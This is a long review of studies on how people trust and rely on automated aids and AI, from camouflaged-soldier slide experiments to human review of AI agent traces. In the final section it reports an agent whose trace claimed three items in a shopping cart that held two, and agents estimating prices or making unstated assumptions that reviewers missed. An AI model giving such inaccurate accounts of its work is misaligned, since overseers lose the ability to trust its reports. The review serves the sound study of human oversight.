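An organisation can also tell reviewers why an aid makes mistakes, with or without a reliability figure. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), the Cameron University group whose students rated automated aids highly but tended to rely on themselves, ran an early test. *The role of trust in automation reliance* reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave them an answer.

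At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err. Students who had learned this trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that was unwarranted.

### The soldier task

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a kind of task that the group ran several times. Participants saw about 200 slides, each for about three-quarters of a second, and about half of the slides contained a soldier. The experimenters told them that a computer routine scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person. If the routine found a probable soldier, participants saw the word "present" and a red circle. Otherwise they saw "absent" and a green circle. They then had as long as they liked to decide whether the slide contained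 a soldier.

Such an aid can err because a rock or a shadow can produce the same contrasts as a person, and a well-hidden soldier may produce hardly any. Someone who learns this knows that the aid has a weakness, but after glimpsing a slide for less than a second, they can't use this to decide whether the red circle they have just seen marks a soldier or a shadow.

In one experiment, participants saw the aid's answer before giving their own. *A Framework of Automation Use* reports that their error rate was 0.27 on slides the aid got wrong and 0.13 on slides it got right, however reliable the aid was. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* gives the same two figures for an experiment with 91 students and 226 slides. Some students worked without an aid, and the aids the others used were right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

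Other participants saw the aid's answer to each slide only after giving their own. At the end, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. Each participant then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per right answer. Among those who had just learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, 23% of participants explained choosing their own answers by writing that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

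In a related experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. If a student made 60 errors and the aid made 30, the student would be right 70% of the time and the aid 85%, so choosing their own answers on ten slides would cost the student 75 cents on average.

Most of these students turned the aid down even after seeing its errors next to their own. In the 2003 studies, telling people why the aid erred was enough to raise reliance. These were separate experiments, but the difference suggests that an explanation can raise reliance when an error count does not.

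### Why one error costs so much trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tracked how people adjusted their trust in an aid from moment to moment. As in the production-line experiments described earlier, the aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. The researchers attribute part of the adjustment to two biases, outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and the contrast effect (judging something by comparison with what came before it).

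Some of this imbalance is reasonable, though. Suppose a person is 90% sure that an aid is sound, meaning right on 95% of slides, and otherwise thinks it is faulty, meaning right on only half. An error is ten times as likely from a faulty aid as from a sound one, so a single error lowers the person's confidence that the aid is sound from 90% to 47%. A right answer is only 1.9 times as likely from a sound aid as from a faulty one, so it takes four right answers in a row to bring that confidence back to at least 90%.

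This reasoning also shows what a reviewer might gain from an explanation. In each case in the table, the reviewer starts out 90% confident that the aid is sound, and the table gives their confidence after one error.

| What the person believes about a sound aid | Chance that a sound aid makes this error | Chance that a faulty aid makes it | Confidence after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is right 95% of the time | 5% | 50% | 47% |
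| It is right 80% of the time | 20% | 50% | 78% |
| It is right half the time on shadowy slides, and this slide is shadowy | 50% | 50% | 90% |

Reviewers who expect an aid to be right 80% of the time are less surprised by an error and lose less trust. A reviewer loses no trust at all if they know that shadows cause errors even in a sound aid and believe that the slide it got wrong was shadowy, because they attribute the error to the slide and trust the aid's other answers as much as before.

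The last row also shows how people could come to trust a bad aid. An aid that is right 60% of the time makes about 80 errors in 200 slides. If a student puts every error down to shadows, none of them counts as evidence against the aid. The student would have to notice errors on clear slides to realise that something else was wrong, and three-quarters of a second is not long enough to be sure that a slide was clear. An explanation that can fit any error therefore preserves trust in a faulty aid as well as a sound one. The numbers in the table are invented, and the soldier studies did not test this model, but the model accounts for both of their findings, the distrust of reliable aids and the unearned trust after an explanation.

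### Preparing people for an imperfect assistant

If surprise is the problem, telling people to expect errors should help even without explaining why the errors happen. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI*, tested this with an assistant that highlighted sentences in emails that seemed to request a meeting. Clicking a highlight let people quickly add the meeting to their calendar. If the assistant missed a request, they had to enter the date and time by hand. In a pretest, people expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% so that it would disappoint them.

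The experiment drew on expectation confirmation theory, which holds that people's satisfaction with a product depends on the gap between what they expected and what they got. It tested three ways to prepare people. A gauge showed that the assistant was 50% accurate. A table gave the assistant's verdicts on four sentences, including a likely mistake in which it did not count "Can we discuss in the morning?" as a request. A slider let people choose between fewer and more detections.

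A first study, with 116 people after exclusions, measured how the preparation affected expectations. People who saw the gauge had just read that the assistant was right 50% of the time, but they still expected it to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for people who did not see the gauge. People who saw the example sentences rated their understanding of the assistant at 5.90 out of 7, compared with 5.44 for people who did not see them.

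In the second study, 325 people each handled 20 emails. Both versions of the assistant were right on ten of them, but their errors differed. The cautious version missed 8 of 13 meeting requests and wrongly highlighted 2 other emails. The eager version missed only 2 of 7 requests but wrongly highlighted 8 emails. The researchers had expected people to prefer the cautious version, but people were more willing to use the eager one and thought it was more accurate (about 71%, versus 58% for the cautious one). This is probably because ignoring a wrong highlight takes less effort than scheduling a meeting by hand.

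Preparation made a clear difference only with the cautious version. People who used it without preparation rated its acceptability 4.56 out of 7, while those who had first seen one of the three designs rated it 5.23. The eager version came close to what people expected, so there was little disappointment to prevent. This pattern fits the idea that people lose less trust over an error they foresaw.

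The results give much less support to the idea that understanding matters. With the cautious version, acceptance fell from start to end by 0.81 points among people who had no preparation, 0.17 among those who saw the slider and 0.29 among those who saw the gauge, although the gauge's effect was only weakly significant. The example sentences had no significant effect, even though they had made people in the first study feel that they understood the assistant. Each group had only around 20 people, and the three designs did not differ significantly from one another. The sentences also mostly showed how the assistant worked and only hinted at why it went wrong, so they are a weak test of the explanation in the soldier studies.

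The slider's result is odd because the researchers had assigned each person a version, and therefore its errors, before the person used the slider. Feeling in control may have made people more forgiving of errors they could not change.

None of the designs made people better or faster at handling their emails. On average, people spent about 15 seconds on the preparation screen, and afterwards they were more willing to use and recommend an assistant that missed most of the meeting requests. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success, which is fair for a product that highlights emails. It would be a serious problem if a similar screen made a pharmacist more comfortable with software that missed most of the dangerous prescriptions.

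### Does admitting a weakness sound like competence?

Explaining an aid's errors may also raise trust in it by changing how people see its developers. A developer who can say exactly why a detector fails sounds like someone who has tested it, so a listener may conclude that the rest of it works. *A Framework of Automation Use* describes Muir's argument that trust in a machine, like trust in a person, grows partly out of technical competence and a sense of fiduciary responsibility. An honest admission of errors might suggest both.

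There is little evidence that candour about errors raises trust. The gauge in the email study was a frank admission, and it made people expect less of the assistant. The 2001 report also describes an experiment by Bliss and colleagues on the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore an alarm that has been wrong before. Publicising the alarm's trustworthiness reduced the effect, so reassurance can restore trust without any admission of error. Neither experiment tested an explanation of why the aid errs, which may affect trust differently from a percentage. The cleanest test would give two groups the same explanation, one from the aid's developer and the other from an outside critic. If candour matters, the developer's version should raise trust more.

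### When the extra trust helps

None of these mechanisms depends on how good the aid is, so the same explanation can improve decisions with one aid and worsen them with another.

Anyone who pays any attention to an aid will make more mistakes when it is wrong than when it is right. The error rates of 0.27 and 0.13 therefore don't by themselves show that people already relied on the aid too much, although *A Framework of Automation Use* interprets them that way. A person who accepted every answer from an excellent aid would have an error rate of 100% when it was wrong and 0% when it was right, and could still be doing the best thing available. The rates also don't show how many errors of each kind people make, because a good aid is rarely wrong. The next table applies both rates to 100 slides for each aid.

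| Aid right on | Aid's own errors | People's errors where the aid was wrong | People's errors where the aid was right | People's errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of slides | 10 | 2.7 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| 75% of slides | 25 | 6.75 | 9.75 | 16.5 |
| 60% of slides | 40 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 18.6 |

This is a rough estimate, because the two rates are averages over the three aids, and the researchers estimated them with signal detection methods instead of counting wrong answers. Still, with the best aid, people made about four times as many errors by rejecting the aid's right answers as by accepting its wrong ones. An explanation that persuaded them to accept every answer would cut their errors from about 14 to 10. With the worst aid, it would raise them from about 19 to 40.

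Most explanations will have a smaller effect than that. On yes-or-no questions, what people gain by giving way depends, as before, on how much more accurate the aid is than they are. If an explanation makes them give way in a larger share of disagreements, and they can't tell which ones to concede, then

change in accuracy = increase in the share conceded × (aid's accuracy − person's accuracy).

Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time alone, and an explanation raises the share of disagreements in which they accept the aid's answer from 30% to 70%. They gain 0.4 × 20 = 8 right answers in every 100 if the aid is right 90% of the time, but lose 0.4 × 10 = 4 if it is right 60% of the time.

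People often underuse good aids, so a gain is realistic. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. According to its subtitle, people use such aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. Errors are not the only cause of underuse. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* describes a study in which most people passed over advice that was never wrong, so explaining errors could not have fixed the problem.

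Later work on robots has tended to treat trust as worth maintaining for its own sake. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) cite studies in which hand-written explanations helped maintain trust in systems that were less than 100% reliable, and they built a way for robots to generate such explanations automatically. But "less than 100% reliable" covers both a system that is right 95% of the time, where maintaining trust is good, and one that is right 55% of the time, where it is probably bad. In the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, a researcher named Wright is more careful, saying that the usefulness of information about an agent's reasoning seems to depend on the context and that researchers need to find out which tasks call for a deeper understanding of that reasoning. Neither source replicates the soldier studies.

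When a reviewer can check the aid's work, the relevant comparison is between the aid and the reviewer with the source document open. The aid may be worse than that reviewer even if it is far better than the reviewer's unaided guess. In the earlier example of an aid with 10 errors in 100 cases, the total time was 400 minutes if the reviewer checked everything and 1,000 if the reviewer checked nothing. If an explanation makes that reviewer comfortable enough to stop checking, the total time more than doubles, even though the aid is right 90% of the time and the explanation is true.

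### How far students and slides carry

That kind of harm could not occur in the soldier task, because the slide was gone before the participants answered and they could only weigh the aid's answer against their own impression. The experiments show that giving a reason for errors can change whom people believe, but not whether it changes how often they open the file, which matters more for most reviewers. The stakes were also small, and participants who were paid by results could earn no more than $5 in coupons.

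It also matters whether people see the aid's answer before forming their own. Those who saw it first were influenced by it, while those who had already committed to an answer mostly chose to rely on themselves over a better aid. The comparison is loose because the first group judged each slide, while the second made a single choice about pay. But reviewers nearly always see the output first, so they are closer to the first group. The distrust that an explanation is supposed to reduce may be weaker among them, and an explanation would then raise trust that was not lacking.

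People do not always rely on an aid less after it makes an error. Lee and Moray, in work that the 2001 report reviews, had people run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Each of its three subsystems could run by hand or automatically, and one failed from time to time. Muir's theory predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly. Participants differed a good deal in how much they liked automation, but once they had put a subsystem under manual or automatic control, they rarely changed it during that session, even after it failed. Explaining a failure can do little to restore reliance among operators who never stopped using the aid, and it may do harm by removing a reason to look into the failure.

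The use of students from one university is probably not the main weakness here. The email study found similar forgiveness among paid online workers, although it measured willingness to use the assistant and found no effect for the example sentences. Laboratory participants differ from real reviewers most in what they know. An image analyst who has spent years looking at terrain may recognise the shadows that confuse a detector, and could then use the same sentence about shadows to judge the image on the screen.

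## Does telling reviewers where an aid fails help them?

Several experiments have tested telling reviewers the conditions under which an aid tends to fail, so that they can recognise risky cases. For example, a warning that an aid tends to fail on photographs with shadows is useful to an image analyst who can see which photographs contain them. These disclosures worked best when people could easily see the condition and knew what to do about it.

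### Conditions that are easy to see

Talone (2019), in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, paired people with a robot in a virtual-reality search operation. The participant watched the perimeter of an area while the robot searched inside it for target objects. The robot was 90% reliable in some environments and 10% reliable in others. Some participants received complete information about its reliability and the factors that influenced it, while others received very little.

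Participants with complete information relied on the robot more where it was 90% reliable and less where it was 10% reliable. An overall figure could not have had this effect. If the robot had spent equal time in each kind of environment, that figure would have been 50%, far from its reliability in either. But the reliability of most aids varies much less than this. The complete briefing also gave both reliability figures and the causes of errors, so the result doesn't show which of them people used.

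Talone also varied how serious it was for the robot to miss an object, but this did not affect how appropriately people relied on it. By the checking rule, a larger loss should justify more caution even where the robot is usually right. Perhaps the simulated consequences did not feel serious enough to change anyone's behaviour.

Similar information may help people notice failures that they would otherwise miss. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, told operators how an automated system's reliability depended on context. The system's reliability was high and constant, and people usually monitor badly under those conditions. These operators detected significantly more failures than participants in earlier experiments who had no information about reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson attribute the gain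 to operators dividing their attention more efficiently, apparently because they understood the automation better.

In the review that accompanied their Michigan experiment, Du and colleagues cite Bagheri and Jamieson as finding no benefit from disclosure, which doesn't match this result. Bagheri and Jamieson published another paper on monitoring in the same year, so Du's group may have meant a different analysis. The comparison with earlier experiments is still a weakness, but Bagheri and Jamieson's study should count as weak evidence for disclosure, not against it.

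### Descriptions attached to risky cases

Modern AI models often have weaknesses that a developer can describe in a sentence, such as confusing two species of woodpecker. Developers can't always fix them, because retraining a model may introduce new weaknesses and the necessary data may be expensive. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, therefore tested whether it helps to tell users about such weaknesses. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers with descriptions of the AI's weaknesses.

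Each participant judged 30 cases. The researchers made up the AI's answers so that they could control its errors. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases from one weak group and 1 of 5 from another. Descriptions such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" appeared only on the ten cases from the weak groups, so people didn't have to recognise the groups themselves.

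| Task | Groups with descriptions | Overall accuracy, compared with people working alone | Accuracy on the described cases, compared with people who saw only the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling real hotel reviews from fake ones | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher | No clear difference |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No clear difference | No clear difference |
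| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher | Higher for woodpeckers |

People with descriptions did better than people working alone in two of the three tasks. But they were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions, which is the comparison that would show what the descriptions added.

The clearest benefit came with the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two kinds apart, but those who saw the AI's answers trusted them and did worse. People who read that the AI confused these birds did better again. The description seems to have undone the harm by leading people to rely on their own skill again. On the satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help and corrected the AI's mistakes whether or not they had a description.

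With the hotel reviews, people had little skill of their own to fall back on, since those who worked alone were right only 56% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions weren't actionable enough, because people who knew that the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. But there was a simple way to use the descriptions. When a question has only two answers and an aid is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on all ten described reviews and accepted it on the other 20 would have got 7 of the ten and 19 of the 20 right, or 87% overall. The AI got 73% right, and people with descriptions did worse. People had similar trouble with reversed confidence scores in *Learning to Trust*. Most people apparently need to be told the conclusion, such as "when the review is this short, the opposite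 answer is usually right".

The descriptions may also have affected decisions on cases that had none. Cabrera and colleagues think people relied on the AI more on these ordinary cases because its errors now seemed confined to a few predictable groups, as in the previous section's example of the shadowy slides. The extra reliance did no harm here because the AI was right on 95% of the ordinary cases, but it would have done harm if the AI had had a third weak group that nobody had found. The evidence for this effect is modest, though. On the ordinary cases, people with the AI did better than people working alone, but Cabrera and colleagues report no significant difference between AI users with and without descriptions. The descriptions also didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI, unlike the explanations in the 2003 soldier studies.

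### Teaching the failure conditions in advance

Reviewers can also get these descriptions in training, before they start work. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar's group, participants studied examples and wrote their own descriptions of where a simulated AI did badly. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better afterwards. Some of that difference may reflect how attentive they were, but the result suggested that people should not have to work out an AI's weak spots alone.

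*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automates this step. Its software uses records of when people were right, when the AI was right and when people used the AI's answer to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too little or too much. A language model describes each group in words, and the software refines the description by finding cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out. For example, it arrived at a description of driving on an uncongested highway at night after an earlier attempt had failed to mention that the road was empty.

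In training, the participant judged a case from one of these groups, saw the AI's answer and learned whether each was right. They then read the description of the group, how well people and the AI did on it, and advice on whether to use the AI's answer there. At the end, the participant repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

In the main test, people said whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light. Each condition had about 50 people, who judged 20 photographs each.

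| Condition | Accuracy | Pressed "Use AI" | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | | |
| People alone | 78.5% | | 5.4 |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| With full training | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| With practice and feedback but no descriptions | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| With full training and advice on each photograph | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 |
| With advice on each photograph but no training | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 |

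Full training raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without training, and it was the only version whose gain was statistically significant. People also worked faster. They did better than either the AI or people working alone, which few earlier experiments achieved.

It is less clear that the descriptions caused the gain. People who practised with feedback but read no descriptions scored only 2.2 points lower than those with full training. The standard error of that gap is about 1.9 points, so the two versions could easily be equally good. The practice version also used examples from groups found by a different method. Mozannar and colleagues argue that the gain didn't come just from familiarity with the task, because people given the practice version didn't beat untrained people. But one version can significantly beat no training while the other doesn't, even if the two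 versions don't differ reliably from each other.

The software's ability to find real weak spots is also doubtful. In a separate test, the researchers simulated AIs and people with known strengths and weaknesses and checked whether the software could recover them. On an index where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the software scored 0.02 on the road photographs and 0.17 on exam questions.

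People who were trained and also shown advice on each photograph pressed "Use AI" on two-thirds of the photographs, but were less accurate than people who were only trained. The increase in reliance is hard to explain, because neither training nor advice raised reliance much on its own.

A second test used multiple-choice exam questions, with GPT-3.5 as the aid. People alone answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, the AI 72.9%, people with the AI 75.0% and trained people 74.4%, so training made no difference. Advice without training lowered accuracy to 69.8% and added about six seconds a question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the AI was much better than the people, so they had few chances to improve on it, and that its explanations often showed when it could not answer. Participants therefore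 already had a sign that some answers were doubtful.

### A warning that applies to every case

Some warnings describe a real limitation of an aid without identifying which cases it affects. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning in October 2025 on 418 people, who matched the UK population in sex, age and region. The participants evaluated an AI that judges whether a mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They learned the AI's average accuracy and a simple rule for assessing moles by features such as asymmetry and colour.

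For each of 15 moles, participants saw a photograph, a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of melanoma, and another for the reliability of that prediction, based on how familiar the image was to the model. A coloured map showed which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. Those with the best accuracy estimates received a bonus, so people gained nothing by simply reporting high or low trust.

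Before the task, the researchers assigned people at random to one of five introductions.

| Introduction | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Minimal information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Both | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitation | The same as "both", plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction, even though the mole is the same |

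Only the limitation group differed reliably from the minimal-information group, and only in its ratings of individual cases. Everyone also completed a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system before and after the task, but the differences between groups disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's general propensity to trust AI and a few other traits.

The warning did not make people more sceptical. The limitation group's average trust in the predictions was 73.1 out of 100, compared with 66.8 in the minimal-information group, and its accuracy estimates were also about 6 points higher. The soldier studies found differences in the same direction. But the warning may not be the reason, because the limitation group also saw two examples that the minimal-information group didn't. The better comparison is with the group that saw the same two examples without the warning. Its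 average trust was about 71, and the 2-point difference was not statistically significant.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and a benchmark of the AI's performance. They used six benchmarks, including the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 moles that the person saw. The limitation and minimal-information groups differed in how well their trust was calibrated on three of the six benchmarks, and in how well their accuracy estimates were calibrated on four. If everyone's ratings rise, they move closer to a high benchmark and further from a low one, so calibration can appear to improve even when people are no better at telling good predictions from bad.

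Each person saw one of five sets of 15 moles, which contained different mixtures of right and wrong predictions. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust was calibrated, and the introduction explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people's experience of particular cases matters more than what they learn in advance.

This comparison exaggerates the difference because most of the benchmarks depended on the set. If everyone had ignored the cases and rated every prediction 70, the distance from those benchmarks would still have varied from set to set, and the set would have explained all of that variation. If everyone had tracked the AI's performance perfectly, the distance would always have been zero and the set would have explained nothing. The trust ratings themselves are a better guide to what influenced people. The set explained about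 6% of the variation in those ratings and the introduction added about 5%, so neither had much influence.

Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, but the participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. They also did not have to diagnose the mole, accept or reject the prediction, or decide whether to see a doctor, so the experiment gives evidence about how people judge an AI after reading about a limitation, but not about whether they act on it.

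Even a reviewer who had to decide would have struggled to use the warning. A photograph doesn't show whether a slight rotation would change the prediction, so the warning gives the reviewer the same reason to doubt the predictions for all 15 moles. The warning would be useful if the reviewer could rotate the image and run the model again to see whether the prediction changed, but the screen in this experiment was a fixed picture.

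### What a failure description needs

These results suggest that telling reviewers where an aid fails helps only if they can see the failure condition, the condition is strongly linked to errors, and they have a way to check the cases that meet it.

A condition may be strongly linked to an aid's errors but hard for reviewers to recognize. In the traffic-light experiment, every participant received a card listing the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photograph. The AI was right on 86% of photographs with no traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four, and 90% of those with more than five. A person who knew which group a photograph belonged to would already know whether it contained a traffic light, and so would not need the AI. The card also listed 75% accuracy in daytime or overcast weather. That condition is easy to see, but the AI's overall accuracy was 78%, so knowing about it hardly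 helps a person predict errors.

A reviewer who spots most of the risky cases may still do worse than one who ignores the tip and checks everything. In the earlier example of 100 scans, an aid made 8 errors on 20 crooked scans and 2 on the other 80. A check cost 4 and a missed error cost 100, so checking only the crooked scans cost 280 in total, compared with 400 for checking everything. If the reviewer recognises only 15 of the crooked scans and mistakes 8 straight ones for crooked, the 23 scans they check contain 6.2 errors on average, and the 77 they skip contain 3.8. The total cost is then 92 + 380 = 472. If software can detect the condition, marking the cases automatically, as Cabrera and colleagues did, is therefore safer than relying on reviewers to remember a briefing.

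Under the checking rule, a check is worthwhile only when a case's chance of error is above the break-even rate, c / (s × L). A failure description divides the cases into a risky group and the rest, and it should change which cases the reviewer checks only if the break-even rate lies between the two groups' error rates. If both error rates are above it, the reviewer should check every case, and if both are below it, none. With Cabrera's AI, the error rates were 5% on ordinary cases and 60% or 80% on the described ones, so the descriptions would have been useful at any break-even rate between 5% and 60%. Both error rates need to come from tests on the current version of the aid, because an update can remove old weaknesses and create new ones.

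A way to check is a source of information other than the aid's answer. Participants could use their own eyesight to check the woodpeckers but had nothing to consult for the reviews. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, made checking easier in a task like the earlier one of choosing between uncrewed vehicles. A map showed hazards, such as thunderstorms, that affected each vehicle's travel time, fuel use or visibility to others. The aid sometimes left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect. All 193 participants saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle, but half also saw which hazards it had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each one. That half could compare these details directly with the map.

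The extra detail made decisions faster and more accurate and reduced workload. A correct decision usually required both choosing the right vehicle and recognising whether the aid's information was accurate, so people did not get credit just for agreeing with the aid. People were otherwise more likely to reject good advice from a less reliable aid, but the detail removed this difference for an aid that was right 65% of the time.

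A display that made errors easy to find did not reduce the extra tendency to accept bad advice from an aid that was right 90% of the time. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check such an aid less, and the display doesn't help someone who isn't looking for errors. Reviewers of a very reliable aid therefore need a reason to check particular cases as well as an easy way to do it. A warning on those cases can give them a reason, but a general reminder that the aid sometimes fails doesn't, because it applies equally to the nine in ten answers that are right.

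## How well do people catch the errors of AI agents?

The reviewers in the earlier experiments mostly had one answer to accept or reject. An AI agent delivers the result of a whole job, and a mistake may be anywhere in the work that produced it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which still relied mainly on human evaluation.

### How reviewing an agent differs from judging one answer

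In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to have an agent work out how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The agent had to find the prices, decide which applied to each child, and calculate the savings. The reviewer got a dollar figure and a trace, which is the record of an agent's steps, reasoning and actions.

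Each step an agent takes builds on the ones before it. If an agent got each of 50 steps right 99% of the time and never repaired a mistake, it would finish only about 60% of its jobs correctly. Real agents repair some mistakes, but this calculation shows why a reviewer who finds a few steps correct has learned little about the result.

The agent also has to decide things that the user never thought about. The aquarium had separate prices for Washington residents, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the twelve participants noticed. If the assumption was wrong, the total could be added correctly and still be wrong for the family, and users could not tell this from the total alone.

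Much of what the reviewer reads is the agent's own account of its work. In another task, according to the trace, the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart. The cart held two, but the participant believed the trace. Sometimes reviewers have no trace to read. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 AI systems that do scientific research. They found that code was available for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

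The same agent may also succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 AI models five times on each task and found that the agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. They measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04, though both succeed 60% of the time. Reviewers can learn which of the first agent's tasks to check, but the second agent's past success on a task barely helps them predict whether it will succeed again.

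People usually review an agent's work after it has finished. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in which developers did little to monitor coding agents as they worked and more often reviewed the results later. By then, an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervision during the run for this reason, and because nobody can list in advance all the ways a flexible agent might fail.

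### Reasonable steps and wrong results

Grunde-McLaughlin's group ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with AI agents. The agent operated a web browser in an interface called Magentic-UI, where users could edit its plan, take over the browser, read the trace, and look at screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as agent users often want to. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve aquarium sums wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. One saw that the agent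 was not on the official website but trusted it anyway.

Mistakes were also harder to define than in a task with an answer key. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Others changed what they wanted after seeing what the agent produced.

The second study tested shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display gave a written justification with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked those the agent had met, and listed the assumptions the agent had made. Participants looked at finished runs and said whether the result was correct. They could also answer that there was too little information, which counted as right for some tasks.

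| Display | Correct judgments on wrong results | Correct judgments on right results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the ranking may partly reflect which tasks were easier. Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong result, they often explained that the agent had worked sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one.

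A reasonable process is evidence of a right answer only if the processes behind wrong answers look less reasonable, and for these agents they often didn't. An agent can visit the right website, open the right directory and misread one entry, and a summary of its steps will look the same as if it had read the entry correctly. The flowchart, which gave the most prominence to the process, had the lowest score on wrong results. But people also struggled without the process, and they went back to the full trace most often when they had the specification.

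### A better interface that raised confidence

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the passage and screenshot that supported it. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with a copy of the original one. Half the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per result and could use the web freely.

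| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Based on counts calculated from the paper's percentages and averages, people rejected no more wrong results with the new interface than with the original. The whole difference in accuracy comes from two correct results that people rejected with the original interface.

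Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measure the differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18. People who correctly rejected a wrong result took 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271 (g = 0.65). The largest effect, 0.85, was on people's confidence when they accepted a wrong result.

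With the original interface, people were noticeably less confident when they wrongly accepted a result than when they rightly accepted one, so a manager could have used low confidence to pick cases for a second look. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped identify wrongly accepted results.

The check marks probably raised participants' confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green mark even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident" with the check mark. Another accepted results because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. But the study did not compare the interface with and without the marks, so another part of the interface may have raised confidence.

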